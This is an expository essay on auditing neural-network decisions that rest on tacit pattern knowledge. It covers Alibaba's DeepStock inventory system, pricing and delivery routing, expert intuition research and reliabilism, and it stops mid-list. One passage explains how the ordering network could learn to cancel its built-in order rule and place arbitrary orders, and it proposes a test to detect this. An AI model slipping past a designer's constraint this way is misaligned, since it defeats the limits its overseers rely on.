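# Auditing machine judgments that rest on tacit pattern knowledge humans lack

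## What tacit pattern knowledge is and how a machine acquires it

Tacit pattern knowledge is a skill at reading patterns. It shows in good judgments, but its holder cannot fully put it into words. A shop buyer who doubles an umbrella order on a hunch, and is right more often than the sales figures alone would explain, has some of it. The idea comes from philosophy and sociology, where it described people. Companies now also leave such judgments to trained neural networks, which decide how much stock to order, what price to set and the order of a van's deliveries. This use is spreading. Gross (2026) reported in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* that retailers planned to speed up their supply-chain AI in the second half of 2026.

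A network can make better decisions than the people and formulas it replaces without any explanation of why a particular decision is right. Often the engineers who built it cannot explain the decision either. The company is still responsible for an empty shelf or an absurd price, so it needs a way to check decisions when it cannot see the reasons for them.

In this field, a policy is any rule that turns the current situation into a decision. It may be one line of arithmetic or a network with billions of adjustable numbers. The products it decides about are called SKUs, short for stock-keeping units. A warehouse counts each distinct product as one SKU, so the same shirt in medium and in large is two SKUs.

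### Knowing without being able to tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularized the idea of tacit knowledge. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) develops this idea with the example of cyclists, who may have no idea how they keep their balance, or quite the wrong idea, and still ride.

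In Polanyi's explanation, someone who recognizes a face attends to the face as a whole and relies on its details without attending to them. People can report what they attend to but little or nothing of what they merely rely on, and if they switch their attention to it, their performance tends to collapse. A batsman who looks at the bat, for example, misses the ball. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, but even then the composite was only one clue among others. Similarly, a medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

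Polanyi also drew on a laboratory experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. Checking a judgment by asking for its grounds can therefore produce a false answer rather than no answer.

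Polanyi considered the objection that a cyclist's knowledge might be put into words, since motion studies can work out which muscular acts make up the skill. He replied that the cyclist had the skill before anyone did the study and could not put it into words then. He added that such studies stay incomplete, because a pupil who has learned all the fragments must still find the knack of combining them. On this view, an outsider such as an auditor may recover part of a rule that its holder cannot state.

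The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the things we call "tacit" have rather little in common. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do but we cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from taking part in the life of a group. Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear.

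Collins finds relational tacit knowledge the least interesting kind in theory. Lynch (2013) studies it anyway in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, arguing that secrets and similar cases show how unclear the line is between tacit and explicit knowledge. In practice, it is the kind to rule out first, because it is the only kind that an auditor can resolve simply by demanding disclosure.

### Unstatable, unprecedented or merely secret

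An auditor who meets a judgment without an explanation may be in any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Like the cyclist and the buyer, the holder of tacit knowledge may be unable to state what it relies on. When questioned, it will give no answer or, as with the shock syllables, a confident but wrong one. But other people often share the skill, so a second experienced buyer can look at the order and say whether it seems sensible.

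The knowledge may also be something people never had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) deals with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without any human knowledge and came to play better than people do. The paper treats human knowledge (H) and what the machine represents (M) as overlapping regions, and describes a search for concepts in M − H, the part only the machine has. A second opinion from a human expert is much less useful here, because a decision that looks wrong to every expert may be a mistake or may be the kind of decision that makes the machine valuable.

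Finally, the knowledge may be secret, or just expensive to extract. Someone could write it down and has not.

Telling these apart from outside can take years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows physicists trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after something sets it vibrating. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported values that no Western laboratory could match. The Russians might have had special crystals developed for military purposes, an impression they did nothing to correct, or they might have been more skilled at hanging the crystal from its thread. In the summer of 1999, during a Moscow physicist's second visit to Glasgow, the group there obtained a high reading from a Russian crystal and then a similar one from a crystal grown in America, so skill explained most of the difference.

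The Glasgow physicists had by then believed the Russian result for about a year without seeing it. They had watched the visitor at work, and when he told them that a change would make the reading worse, it did. People can't judge a neural network's character by working beside it for a week, but they can check whether its predictions come true, as the physicists did with the visitor's.

Collins would object to the comparison. In Collins's view, animals and machines can do things, but we should not say they have knowledge, because they do not share our social life and intentions. An auditor can leave this dispute unresolved, because the orders a network places are good or bad whichever side is right.

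### How DeepStock learns to order stock

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of the same name that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, uses to restock the warehouses of its shopping platform Tmall. By October 2025, the system was setting the orders for every product whose inventory Alibaba manages on Tmall, more than 1 million SKU-warehouse combinations.

The machine acquires tacit pattern knowledge through deep reinforcement learning. A neural network makes decisions, a scoring rule assigns a number to their consequences, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that its later decisions score better.

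The state is everything the network receives as input when an order is due. In Alibaba's tests, 190 features describe the product and its circumstances. These include fixed features, such as product category, supplier, profit margin and lead time (the days between placing an order and receiving it), and features that change over time, such as coming promotions, the season and recent social media trends. The state also includes the stock on the shelf and every shipment on its way.

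The action is the number of units to order.

The loss is a penalty that training tries to make small. In the textbook version, each unit that customers wanted and could not get adds a cost b, and each unit left over at the end of the day adds a cost h. With b at 0.9 and h at 0.1, which Xie and colleagues use in their synthetic experiments, running ten umbrellas short costs 9 and having ten left over costs 1. Alibaba cannot easily use this loss because both costs are hard to estimate, and once a product has sold out, nobody records the customers who would have bought it, a problem known as censored demand. So the company scores two things it can observe. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with the product sold out. The turnover time is average leftover stock divided by average daily sales, or roughly how many days a unit sits in the warehouse. In the published test, cutting the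 stockout rate by one percentage point counted for about as much as cutting turnover time by two days.

That exchange rate matters for an audit because it is one of the few places where a person wrote down what the system is for, and there is no written account of how the network does it.

Alibaba trained the network by replaying past demand in a simulator. It used the daily histories of 50,000 randomly chosen SKUs from July to September 2024, 90 days each, and kept 5,000 more to decide when to stop training. Each simulation starts with an empty warehouse and moves forward one day at a time. The network places an order every few days, typically four or seven, and the goods arrive typically five or seven days later. Meanwhile, the recorded demand draws down the stock. If the warehouse has 40 units and customers want 50, it sells 40 and starts the next day with whatever shipment is due. For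 days when the real product sold out, Alibaba estimates the missing demand from the time it ran out, so the network learns partly from guesses. Xie and colleagues take the system's later success as a sign that the guesses were sound, which is reasonable but indirect evidence.

The difficulty for any learner is that an order has consequences well after the day on which it goes out. The algorithm Alibaba settled on, deep deterministic policy gradient, handles this with a second network, called the critic, which estimates the total loss that will follow from placing order *a* in state *s*. Write that estimate as Q(*s*, *a*). Each replayed step supplies a state, an order, an immediate loss *r* and the next state *s′*, and training pushes the critic toward agreement with itself across the step:

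Q(*s*, *a*) ≈ *r* + the smallest value of Q(*s′*, *a′*) over all possible next orders *a′*

The expected loss from now on should equal the loss just incurred plus the expected loss from the next state, provided the next order is the best available. As the critic improves, the algorithm shifts the ordering network slightly toward orders that the critic gives a lower expected loss. Then the replay runs again. One training run at this scale takes about 24 hours, and Alibaba did ten in succession for the published test, each with different settings.

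No buyer ever marks an order as right or wrong, and DeepStock does not copy anyone's hunches. A machine trained this way can end up with patterns that no person had. One network learns from all 4.5 million product-days in the training set, whereas Alibaba's earlier learning system needed a separate model for each group of similar products. No human buyer has had experience on that scale, but this does not show that DeepStock has found anything new about demand. Xie and colleagues report better orders but leave open whether these rest on regularities that a good buyer would recognize.

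The network outputs numbers, not a description of the patterns it has found. Its engineers can print every weight in it, which in one respect seems to make it more open to inspection than a cyclist, but people can so far interpret the printout of a very large network only in part. Collins calls anything with an order that someone could read as information a string, and a string such as this printout has no meaning until somebody interprets it. The printout also goes out of date, because Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data.

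Some of the obscurity is also due to secrecy. Xie and colleagues say that their paper, like those on comparable systems at Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD.com, omits many implementation details to protect corporate confidentiality. A single unexplained order can thus involve all three situations, and an outside auditor should find out early how much of the obscurity a signed non-disclosure agreement would remove.

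### The order rule

A reinforcement-learning network usually outputs the order quantity directly. In DeepStock the network outputs a target for total stock, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest:

order = max(learned target − total stock, 0)

Total stock is the units on hand plus the units in transit. If the target for an umbrella is 120 and total stock is 85, the system orders 35. If total stock were 130, the difference would be negative and the system would order nothing. Anyone can follow the subtraction, but the reader cannot see why the target is 120 and not 90 or 200.

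The version that performed best takes the target apart one step further. The network outputs five weights, and the target is the sum of five quantities multiplied by those weights: recent demand, longer-run demand, a short-range forecast, a longer-range forecast and a constant. With invented numbers, the umbrella's target might come about like this:

| Quantity | Value | Weight from the network | Contribution |
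|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term past demand | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| Long-term past demand | 25 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Short-term forecast | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Long-term forecast | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Constant | 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Target | | | 120 |

With this information, a manager can see that the short-range forecast accounts for half of the target and can ask whether the forecast is any good. But nobody can say why the forecast deserves a weight of 1.5 for this umbrella this week, and the same network may give it 0.7 for another product tomorrow. The resulting decisions, which Xie and colleagues call interpretable, are interpretable only in the last two steps of the calculation.

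The form was imposed mainly because reinforcement learning without it performed badly unless engineers found the right training settings, which change from one dataset to the next. Readability was a side benefit. "Order up to a target" is an old idea in inventory theory, called base stock, and in simplified models the best possible policy is known to have that form. Building it in rules out silly behavior early in training. The subtraction discourages large orders when the warehouse is already full, and the weighted sum makes orders rise with demand. The form also keeps simulated stock within a narrower range, so training revisits similar situations more often and the critic converges sooner. On Alibaba's test data, the same algorithm without the subtraction or the weighted sum raised the share of days on which products were sold out by 10 percentage points and held stock about six days longer.

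Xie and colleagues add a caveat that an auditor should take seriously: the network can in principle learn to undo the rule. The reason is that the network which sets the target also receives the current stock as an input. To place any order *q* it likes, it need only output a target equal to total stock plus *q*, and the subtraction cancels:

max((total stock + *q*) − total stock, 0) = *q*

If there are 85 umbrellas in the system and the target is 585, the order is for 500. The designers expect the target to depend mainly on the features that predict demand and hardly at all on current stock, but nothing forces it to. The rule steers learning toward sensible orders, but it isn't a guardrail, which is a fixed limit on decisions that holds whatever the system recommends.

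An auditor with access to the network can at least test whether the subtraction has its intended meaning by holding the 190 features fixed, changing only the stock figures, and watching the target. If the target stays near 120 whether the company has 20 umbrellas or 200, the subtraction has that meaning.

### Prices and delivery routes

Pricing systems learn in a similar way but from less informative data. Recorded demand can be replayed against warehouse orders that nobody placed, because the number of people who want an umbrella today depends little on how many the warehouse ordered last week. But a different price would have changed demand, and the records don't show what that demand would have been. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues dealt with this on Tmall, where their networks set real prices for thousands of products from July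 2018. They had no simulator of the market, and a network that learned from scratch on live customers would have lost money, so they first trained it on logged prices set by human specialists and older rules, together with the results. Such a network first absorbs the specialists' judgment, including whatever they could not have explained, and then gradually departs from it as it gains its own experience. Designers also build known theory into pricing networks. In *Scalable Dynamic Pricing of Substitutable Products through Structure-Guided Policy Learning* (2026), a policy that incorporated results from a standard model of customer choice came within 0.3% of the best possible revenue on small problems, compared with 0.4% for a related policy. The simulated customers behaved exactly as the model assumes, which real customers may not.

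*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest of the same name, which Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran to find delivery routes that reflect the tacit knowledge of experienced drivers. Amazon's planning software proposes a route, but drivers often depart from it because they know where they can park, when traffic is bad and which stops go well together. Contestants received 6,112 routes that drivers had followed in five American metropolitan areas, and had to predict the order of stops on another 3,072. The judges scored 45 final entries by how closely the predicted sequences resembled the drivers' own.

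The winning entry used no neural network. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, first computed the fastest possible route for the stops in each of 1,107 good driver routes. The drivers' versions took 12.9% longer on average, so drivers evidently wanted something other than the shortest drive. Cook and colleagues then looked for regularities by eye. Drivers tended to finish one of Amazon's planning zones before starting the next, and the order of the zones could partly be inferred from their labels. On the contest's scale, where 0 is a perfect match and a random order of stops scores about 0.92, the fastest routes scored 0.070. Keeping zones together lowered the score to 0.049, and the full set of rules lowered it to 0.020. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) automatically recovered readable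 zone rules from the same data, and these predicted new routes better than learned travel costs between pairs of stops did.

So a fair part of what looked like the drivers' tacit skill fits into a few sentences about zones, though it may never have been the drivers' skill. Amazon did not release the routes its software had proposed, and Cook and colleagues concede that without them they cannot tell how far their rules reproduce the drivers' judgment and how far Amazon's own planning process. If the rules mostly reproduce Amazon's process, the contestants spent months rediscovering something that Amazon could have written down for them. The knowledge would again have been merely secret, although to the contestants it looked just like tacit skill.

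### What an audit is

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and establishing how far something meets set criteria. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces this definition. Auditors must not be responsible for what they examine, though they may belong to the same organization. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) are written for management systems but can also be used for other kinds of audit.

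Under that definition, an auditor needs criteria but does not have to understand how a decision came about. Criteria are easier to set for a stock-ordering policy than for a chess concept, because the company can decide in advance what stockout rate and turnover time it will accept, or require an improvement on the previous policy. Independence is harder to achieve. Three of DeepStock's seven authors work for Alibaba's Taobao & Tmall Group, so the published results, which show stock moving faster with no visible rise in stockouts, come from a company's tests of its own system.

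An auditor can use four kinds of evidence. Reasons are accounts of why the target is 120, either produced by the system or extracted by an analyst. Even honest reasons may be incomplete. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found that models trained directly on examples predict people's preferences better than models confined to stated criteria. A track record comes from comparing past decisions with their outcomes, or from replaying the policy on old data. An experiment applies the new policy to some products and keeps the incumbent policy for others over the same weeks. Limits show only how much damage a wrong number can do, not whether 120 is right. If the company caps each umbrella order at 200 units, the auditor can work out the largest possible mistake on any one order without knowing how the network arrives at its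 target.

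## When an intuitive judgment can be trusted

Before gathering any of this evidence, an auditor can ask whether the system had a fair chance to learn its task. Psychologists developed this method for judging people's intuitions, and it suits tacit knowledge because it doesn't require anyone to explain a judgment.

In their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on most points, including when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were flawed, while Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuitions were good.

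### Two traditions and two conditions

Researchers in Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, study experienced people at work. The tradition grew out of research on chess masters, who quickly see good moves that weaker players often never consider. Klein and two colleagues then studied the commanders of firefighting companies and found that they usually thought of only one plan, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, and changed or dropped it only if they foresaw a problem. In a later study by other researchers, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first describe how. By asking them about particular incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues the nurses had used. Some were new to the medical literature,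 and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Researchers in Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, look for systematic errors in judgment. In 1955 Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling persisted, and he named it the illusion of validity.

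To reconcile the two sets of cases, Kahneman and Klein start from a definition by Herbert Simon, for whom intuition is simply recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Two conditions follow:

1. The environment must be regular enough to predict. There must be stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next.
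2. The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is quick and clear.

The cues must be specifiable in principle, but the expert doesn't have to be able to specify them. For example, a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how.

A burning building probably meets the first condition, because there are likely to be early signs that it will collapse. The future price of a single share does not, because the current price already reflects whatever the public knows. Even in a regular environment, good judgments can turn out badly. A good poker player loses many hands, and a shop can sell out after a good inventory order, so an auditor learns little from one bad result. The second condition, a chance to learn the signs, can fail even where the first holds. Firefighters may know house fires well and still have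 had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its structural supports is unexpectedly damaged.

### Confidence and uneven skill

Kahneman and Klein find that people mostly can't feel which of their intuitions are sound, because an intuition that comes from skill feels much like one that comes from a crude mental shortcut. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. A buyer who hears from three colleagues that umbrellas are about to sell out will feel surer than after hearing it from one, even if all three read the same article.

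How closely confidence matches accuracy varies by field. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. American weather forecasters do much better. In one study, it rained on 90% of the occasions when they had put the chance at 90%. They make similar forecasts every day and find out within 24 hours whether they were right. Confidence can therefore be informative, but the only way to tell whether it is informative is to compare it with outcomes.

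Skill can also vary within one job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Financial analysts may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Financial auditors may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse with signs of fraud.

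The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier sorted occupations in this way. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that researchers reached opposite conclusions about experts because some studied people who predict behavior and others studied static fields such as physics.

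A stock-ordering system predicts the total demand of many customers, which is usually steadier than the behavior of one patient or one job applicant. Stock ordering may therefore not belong on the bad list, even though retail demand is human behavior. For a new kind of task, the lists are more useful for choosing which questions to ask than for deciding whether to trust the judgment.

### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

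Practice with quick feedback can also make a judge worse. A physician in an early 20th-century New York hospital was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid fever. He felt patients' tongues before making his predictions, which were always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce wicked learning environments, where feedback is misleading, poor or missing, as opposed to kind ones, where it is accurate and plentiful. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) make the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply what they learned. An environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

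A manager who hires people by test score can easily misjudge how well the test works. If the company rejects everyone who scores below 10, the manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. If the local university lowers its standards, the best applicants may disappear without the manager noticing. If new hires do well partly because they have excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. The manager may also be judging by something irrelevant, such as appearance.

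A larger sample reduces random error but may not correct a systematic mismatch. Ten thousand successful hires do not show how the rejected applicants would have performed. Retailers have a similar problem with censored demand, the lost sales that nobody records. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which censored demand led people to underestimate average demand, even when they were trained in supply chains and paid to be accurate.

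Hogarth and colleagues allow that a changing environment can be kind rather than wicked if the pattern of change is learnable, as with the seasons.

### Formulas against clinicians

People have compared expert intuition with mechanical rules since the 1920s. In a 1943 study, counselors predicted college freshmen's grades after interviewing them and reviewing a thick file of tests and personal details. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record matched the counselors for women and beat them for men. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies, and in almost all of them a formula did at least as well as the human judges.

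*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a much larger review covering human health and behavior, found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Of its 136 studies, 63 favored the mechanical method, 65 showed no real difference and 8 favored the clinicians. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) notes that in most of the studies the clinicians had all the data the formula used and more. It also found that the clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

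Grove and Meehl treat this as close to a general law, and attribute the eight exceptions to chance and the clinicians' extra information. Kahneman and Klein conclude more narrowly that people do worse than formulas where cues are weak, because a formula can detect a faint regularity and apply it consistently. Formulas also do better in highly predictable work, such as running an airport train, where people fail mainly through occasional lapses of attention. Between these extremes, people with good feedback usually find the strong cues themselves.

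An experiment published in 1970 by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg shows the value of consistency. He asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using their scores on a personality test. From each clinician's answers, he worked out how much weight that clinician gave to each of 11 scales, and he used the resulting formula to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' own weights in the same way to every case.

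When a vendor reports that a network beats the company's buyers, an auditor should remember that the network may have found patterns nobody knew, or may only be applying the buyers' own patterns more consistently. Most of the winning methods in Meehl's literature were simple enough to write on a page, and they predicted things like grades, relapse and parole violations, so their success doesn't show that neural networks in general deserve trust.

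### Does a good record justify belief without reasons?

Suppose the network's orders have been good for a year and nobody can say why. Is the company justified in trusting the next one? This is a version of an old philosophical question.

According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable and can't defend the belief. In the best-known version, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a reliable process is one that produces mostly true beliefs, such as normal vision or memory. Beliefs that come from a process such as wishful thinking are unjustified. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. The main rival view, evidentialism, requires that the believer's evidence support the belief.

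The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) treats as one of the theory's main challenges. Norman is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. His belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet most people feel that he is not justified in holding it.

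Goldman replied that people judge such cases by consulting mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This explains their reaction but does not obviously show that it is mistaken. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as vision did. Norman's power seems to have come from nowhere, so it does not appear to meet this condition.

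Like Norman, a company with an untested network has no evidence that the network is reliable, even if it is excellent. Comparing thousands of orders with their results can provide that evidence, and then an evidentialist can accept the company's trust in the network as readily as a reliabilist can. The dispute between the two views therefore matters less to an audit than it first seems to. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, also favors combining them.

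In *Beyond transparency*, Juan Manuel Durán (2025) applies the reliabilist idea to software. He looks outside the algorithm for the justification for trusting it, rather than making that justification depend on transparency. Someone still has to establish that the algorithm is reliable, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026) conclude in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that this requires an institutionalized division of labor. At a retailer, for example, one team might test the network while the planners rely on that team's findings.

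A more practical difficulty for reliabilism is the generality problem. When someone sees a dog through a window, Beddor asks, is the process vision, vision of a dog, or vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon? Each description may have a different success rate. An order for umbrellas belongs to the class of all the network's orders, but also to its orders for seasonal goods and its orders for seasonal goods in a wet week before a holiday. The broadest class has plenty of cases, but its success rate may be a poor guide to umbrella orders. The narrowest may have no cases. There is no formula for choosing the right class, but an auditor can at least choose the classes before seeing the results, so that nobody picks the one that looks best.

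### The two conditions applied to machines

The first condition applies to a machine much as it does to a person. A network can use weaker regularities than a buyer can, but no amount of training will let it predict something that the available data contain no information about.

The second condition takes more work to check, because a machine may learn in an artificial setting. DeepStock's simulator, which gives instant scores, is a kind environment by design, and Hogarth and colleagues recommend building such environments for people too. In their experiments, people who experienced simulated outcomes gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. But training in a simulator is useful only to the extent that the simulator matches the real warehouse.

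The dates covered by DeepStock's training data partly show how well that data matches the conditions the network will face. The published training data covered a single summer, and the 90-day window used for retraining never holds a full year, so the network can't learn from such data how December differs from June. The demand forecasts it receives may fill part of this gap if they draw on longer histories. An auditor can ask whether they do without inspecting the network's internals.

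Some decisions in a company offer much better chances to learn than others. In the table, a dagger (†) marks the author's own assessment, which is not based on a study of that decision.

| Decision | Number of cases | Delay of feedback | Is the outcome fully seen? | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly replenishment | Very many: over 1 million SKU-warehouse combinations at Alibaba | One to three weeks† | No: sales missed after a sell-out go unrecorded (Larrick and Feiler) | Fairly high outside promotions and fads† |
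| Markdown pricing | Many products, but few price cuts on each† | Days for sales, weeks for the season's profit† | No: only sales at the price charged† | Moderate: competitors and seasons change† |
| New product launch | Few, and often unlike one another† | Months† | Partly: nobody sees what another launch plan would have sold† | Low† |
| Delivery routing | Many: 6,112 driven routes in Amazon's contest data | Same day† | Mostly for the route driven, not for the alternatives† | High for streets and parking, lower for traffic† |

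Replenishment and routing come closest to the conditions in which weather forecasters learn to forecast well, and launches are furthest from them. Markdowns are deceptive because the feedback is quick and plentiful but shows results only for the price charged.

Formulas have their largest advantage over people when cues are weak, so a poor environment alone is no reason to hand the decision back to people. But Kahneman and Klein also agree that an algorithm needs the right variables, a measurable goal, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify its cost, and conditions unlikely to change and make it obsolete. Many launches lack similar cases and stable conditions, and for those the company has little reason to rely heavily on either the network or the buyer.

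One network may make both easy and hard decisions, and its average score will hide how much worse it does on the hard ones. Suppose 99 of every 100 orders are routine and one is for a new product. If the network does well on 95% of the routine orders but only 40% of the new-product orders, its overall score is about 94%. A system with fractionated skill needs a separate score for each kind of task.

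### Where the comparison with people fails

A machine's advantage in number of cases is smaller than it looks. A buyer who placed 50 orders every working day for 20 years would place about 250,000. At one order a week for each product, a single pass through DeepStock's training data gives more than 600,000. But all 50,000 products went through the same summer, with the same heat waves and holidays, while the buyer's orders span 20 years.

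A company can also test a machine in ways that no employee would tolerate. It can freeze a copy, give it the same case a thousand times, change one input and watch the result, or run it on a situation that has never occurred. An employee would remember the earlier answers and guess the purpose of the test. The auditor therefore does not have to infer a machine's skill from its training history alone, as is often necessary with a person.

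People have an advantage over machines in unfamiliar situations. Kahneman and Klein say the ability to notice that a case is abnormal is a mark of real expertise, and they mention logistics specialists among the professionals who typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. A network like DeepStock returns a target for any numbers it receives, even ones unlike any in its training data, unless its designers have added a way for it to return no target.

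Mistakes by one network can also add up to a larger total error than mistakes by many buyers. Suppose 1,000 orders are each wrong by 10 units. If many buyers placed them independently, and each was as likely to order too much as too little, most of the errors would cancel, typically leaving the total off by about 300 units. If one network misread the same signal for every product and erred in the same direction each time, the total would be off by 10,000. Buyers who follow the same trade news also make mistakes together, though rarely all by the same amount on the same day.

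## Whether the system can be made to give its reasons

The most obvious way to check an order for 120 umbrellas is to ask why it isn't 90. The answer helps only if it identifies what produced the number. Psychologists have tested how well people can identify what produced their own judgments, and the results give auditors reason to be cautious about relying on interviews.

### How well people report their own reasons

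*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which passersby picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, all of them identical. The 52 participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

In another of their experiments, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they said they chose Tide because their mother used it or because they liked the box.

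Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a judgment often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than looking back at the process that produced it. People explaining their choice of stockings, for example, may cite quality because it is a plausible reason, even if the stockings' position influenced them. Such a report can be correct if the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, but only in the way that an outsider's guess would be.

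People can even credit a plausible cause that had no effect and deny the real one. In a 1931 experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of making a pendulum. Some of them had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. Everyone in this group credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

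Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but say they were bad at finding them, since their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call their article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but note that no experimental research program had continued the work.

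### A skill that could be explained after all

A person who can't give the reasons for a judgment may still be using reasons that someone else can find. Professional chick sexers separate newly hatched males from females for egg producers, at about 1,000 chicks an hour. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these experts often claim to have no idea how they decide. They look at the chick's rear end and see its sex.

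Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the parts that mattered in pictures of chicks' genitals. They noticed that a bead within the circles, about the size of a pinhead, bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females. They drew the difference on a single sheet, with directions for finding the bead and a comparison of the male shape to a ball or a watermelon.

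Novices then sorted 18 pictures twice. They got 60.5% right before instruction, a little better than guessing, and 84% right after about a minute with the sheet. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job scored 72% on the same pictures. Novices who took the test twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time, so practice did not explain the gain.

The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the scores. Biederman and Shiffrar compared how often novices and professionals got each picture right. The correlation between the two groups rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it (1 would be a perfect match). The sheet had led the novices to get mostly the same pictures wrong as the professionals, which suggests that it captured something the professionals used rather than a different trick that happened to work.

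Learning the simple rule did not turn the novices into expert chick sexers. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, whereas professionals, who score above 98% at work, know how to hold a live chick and can squeeze it to see the bead change shape. By their own estimate, professionals reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months, then spent years learning the rare types, for which the rule often fails even though it covers the common ones. Similarly, a rule that an analyst extracts from a stock-ordering network may describe most of its orders but miss the unusual ones, where a mistake is most likely.

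### How much of a judgment fits into words

The chick study shows that outsiders can recover part of a skill. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much can be recovered in other fields by comparing models that learn from stated criteria with models that learn directly from examples. Their dataset holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of them, in 42 prediction tasks from seven fields. People had already made these judgments in their daily lives, such as when editors put a news story on the homepage, reviewers accepted a paper, or readers voted for a joke.

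For each task they built three models:

1. The first uses only computer programs that check a text, for instance whether a change to some software passes its tests.
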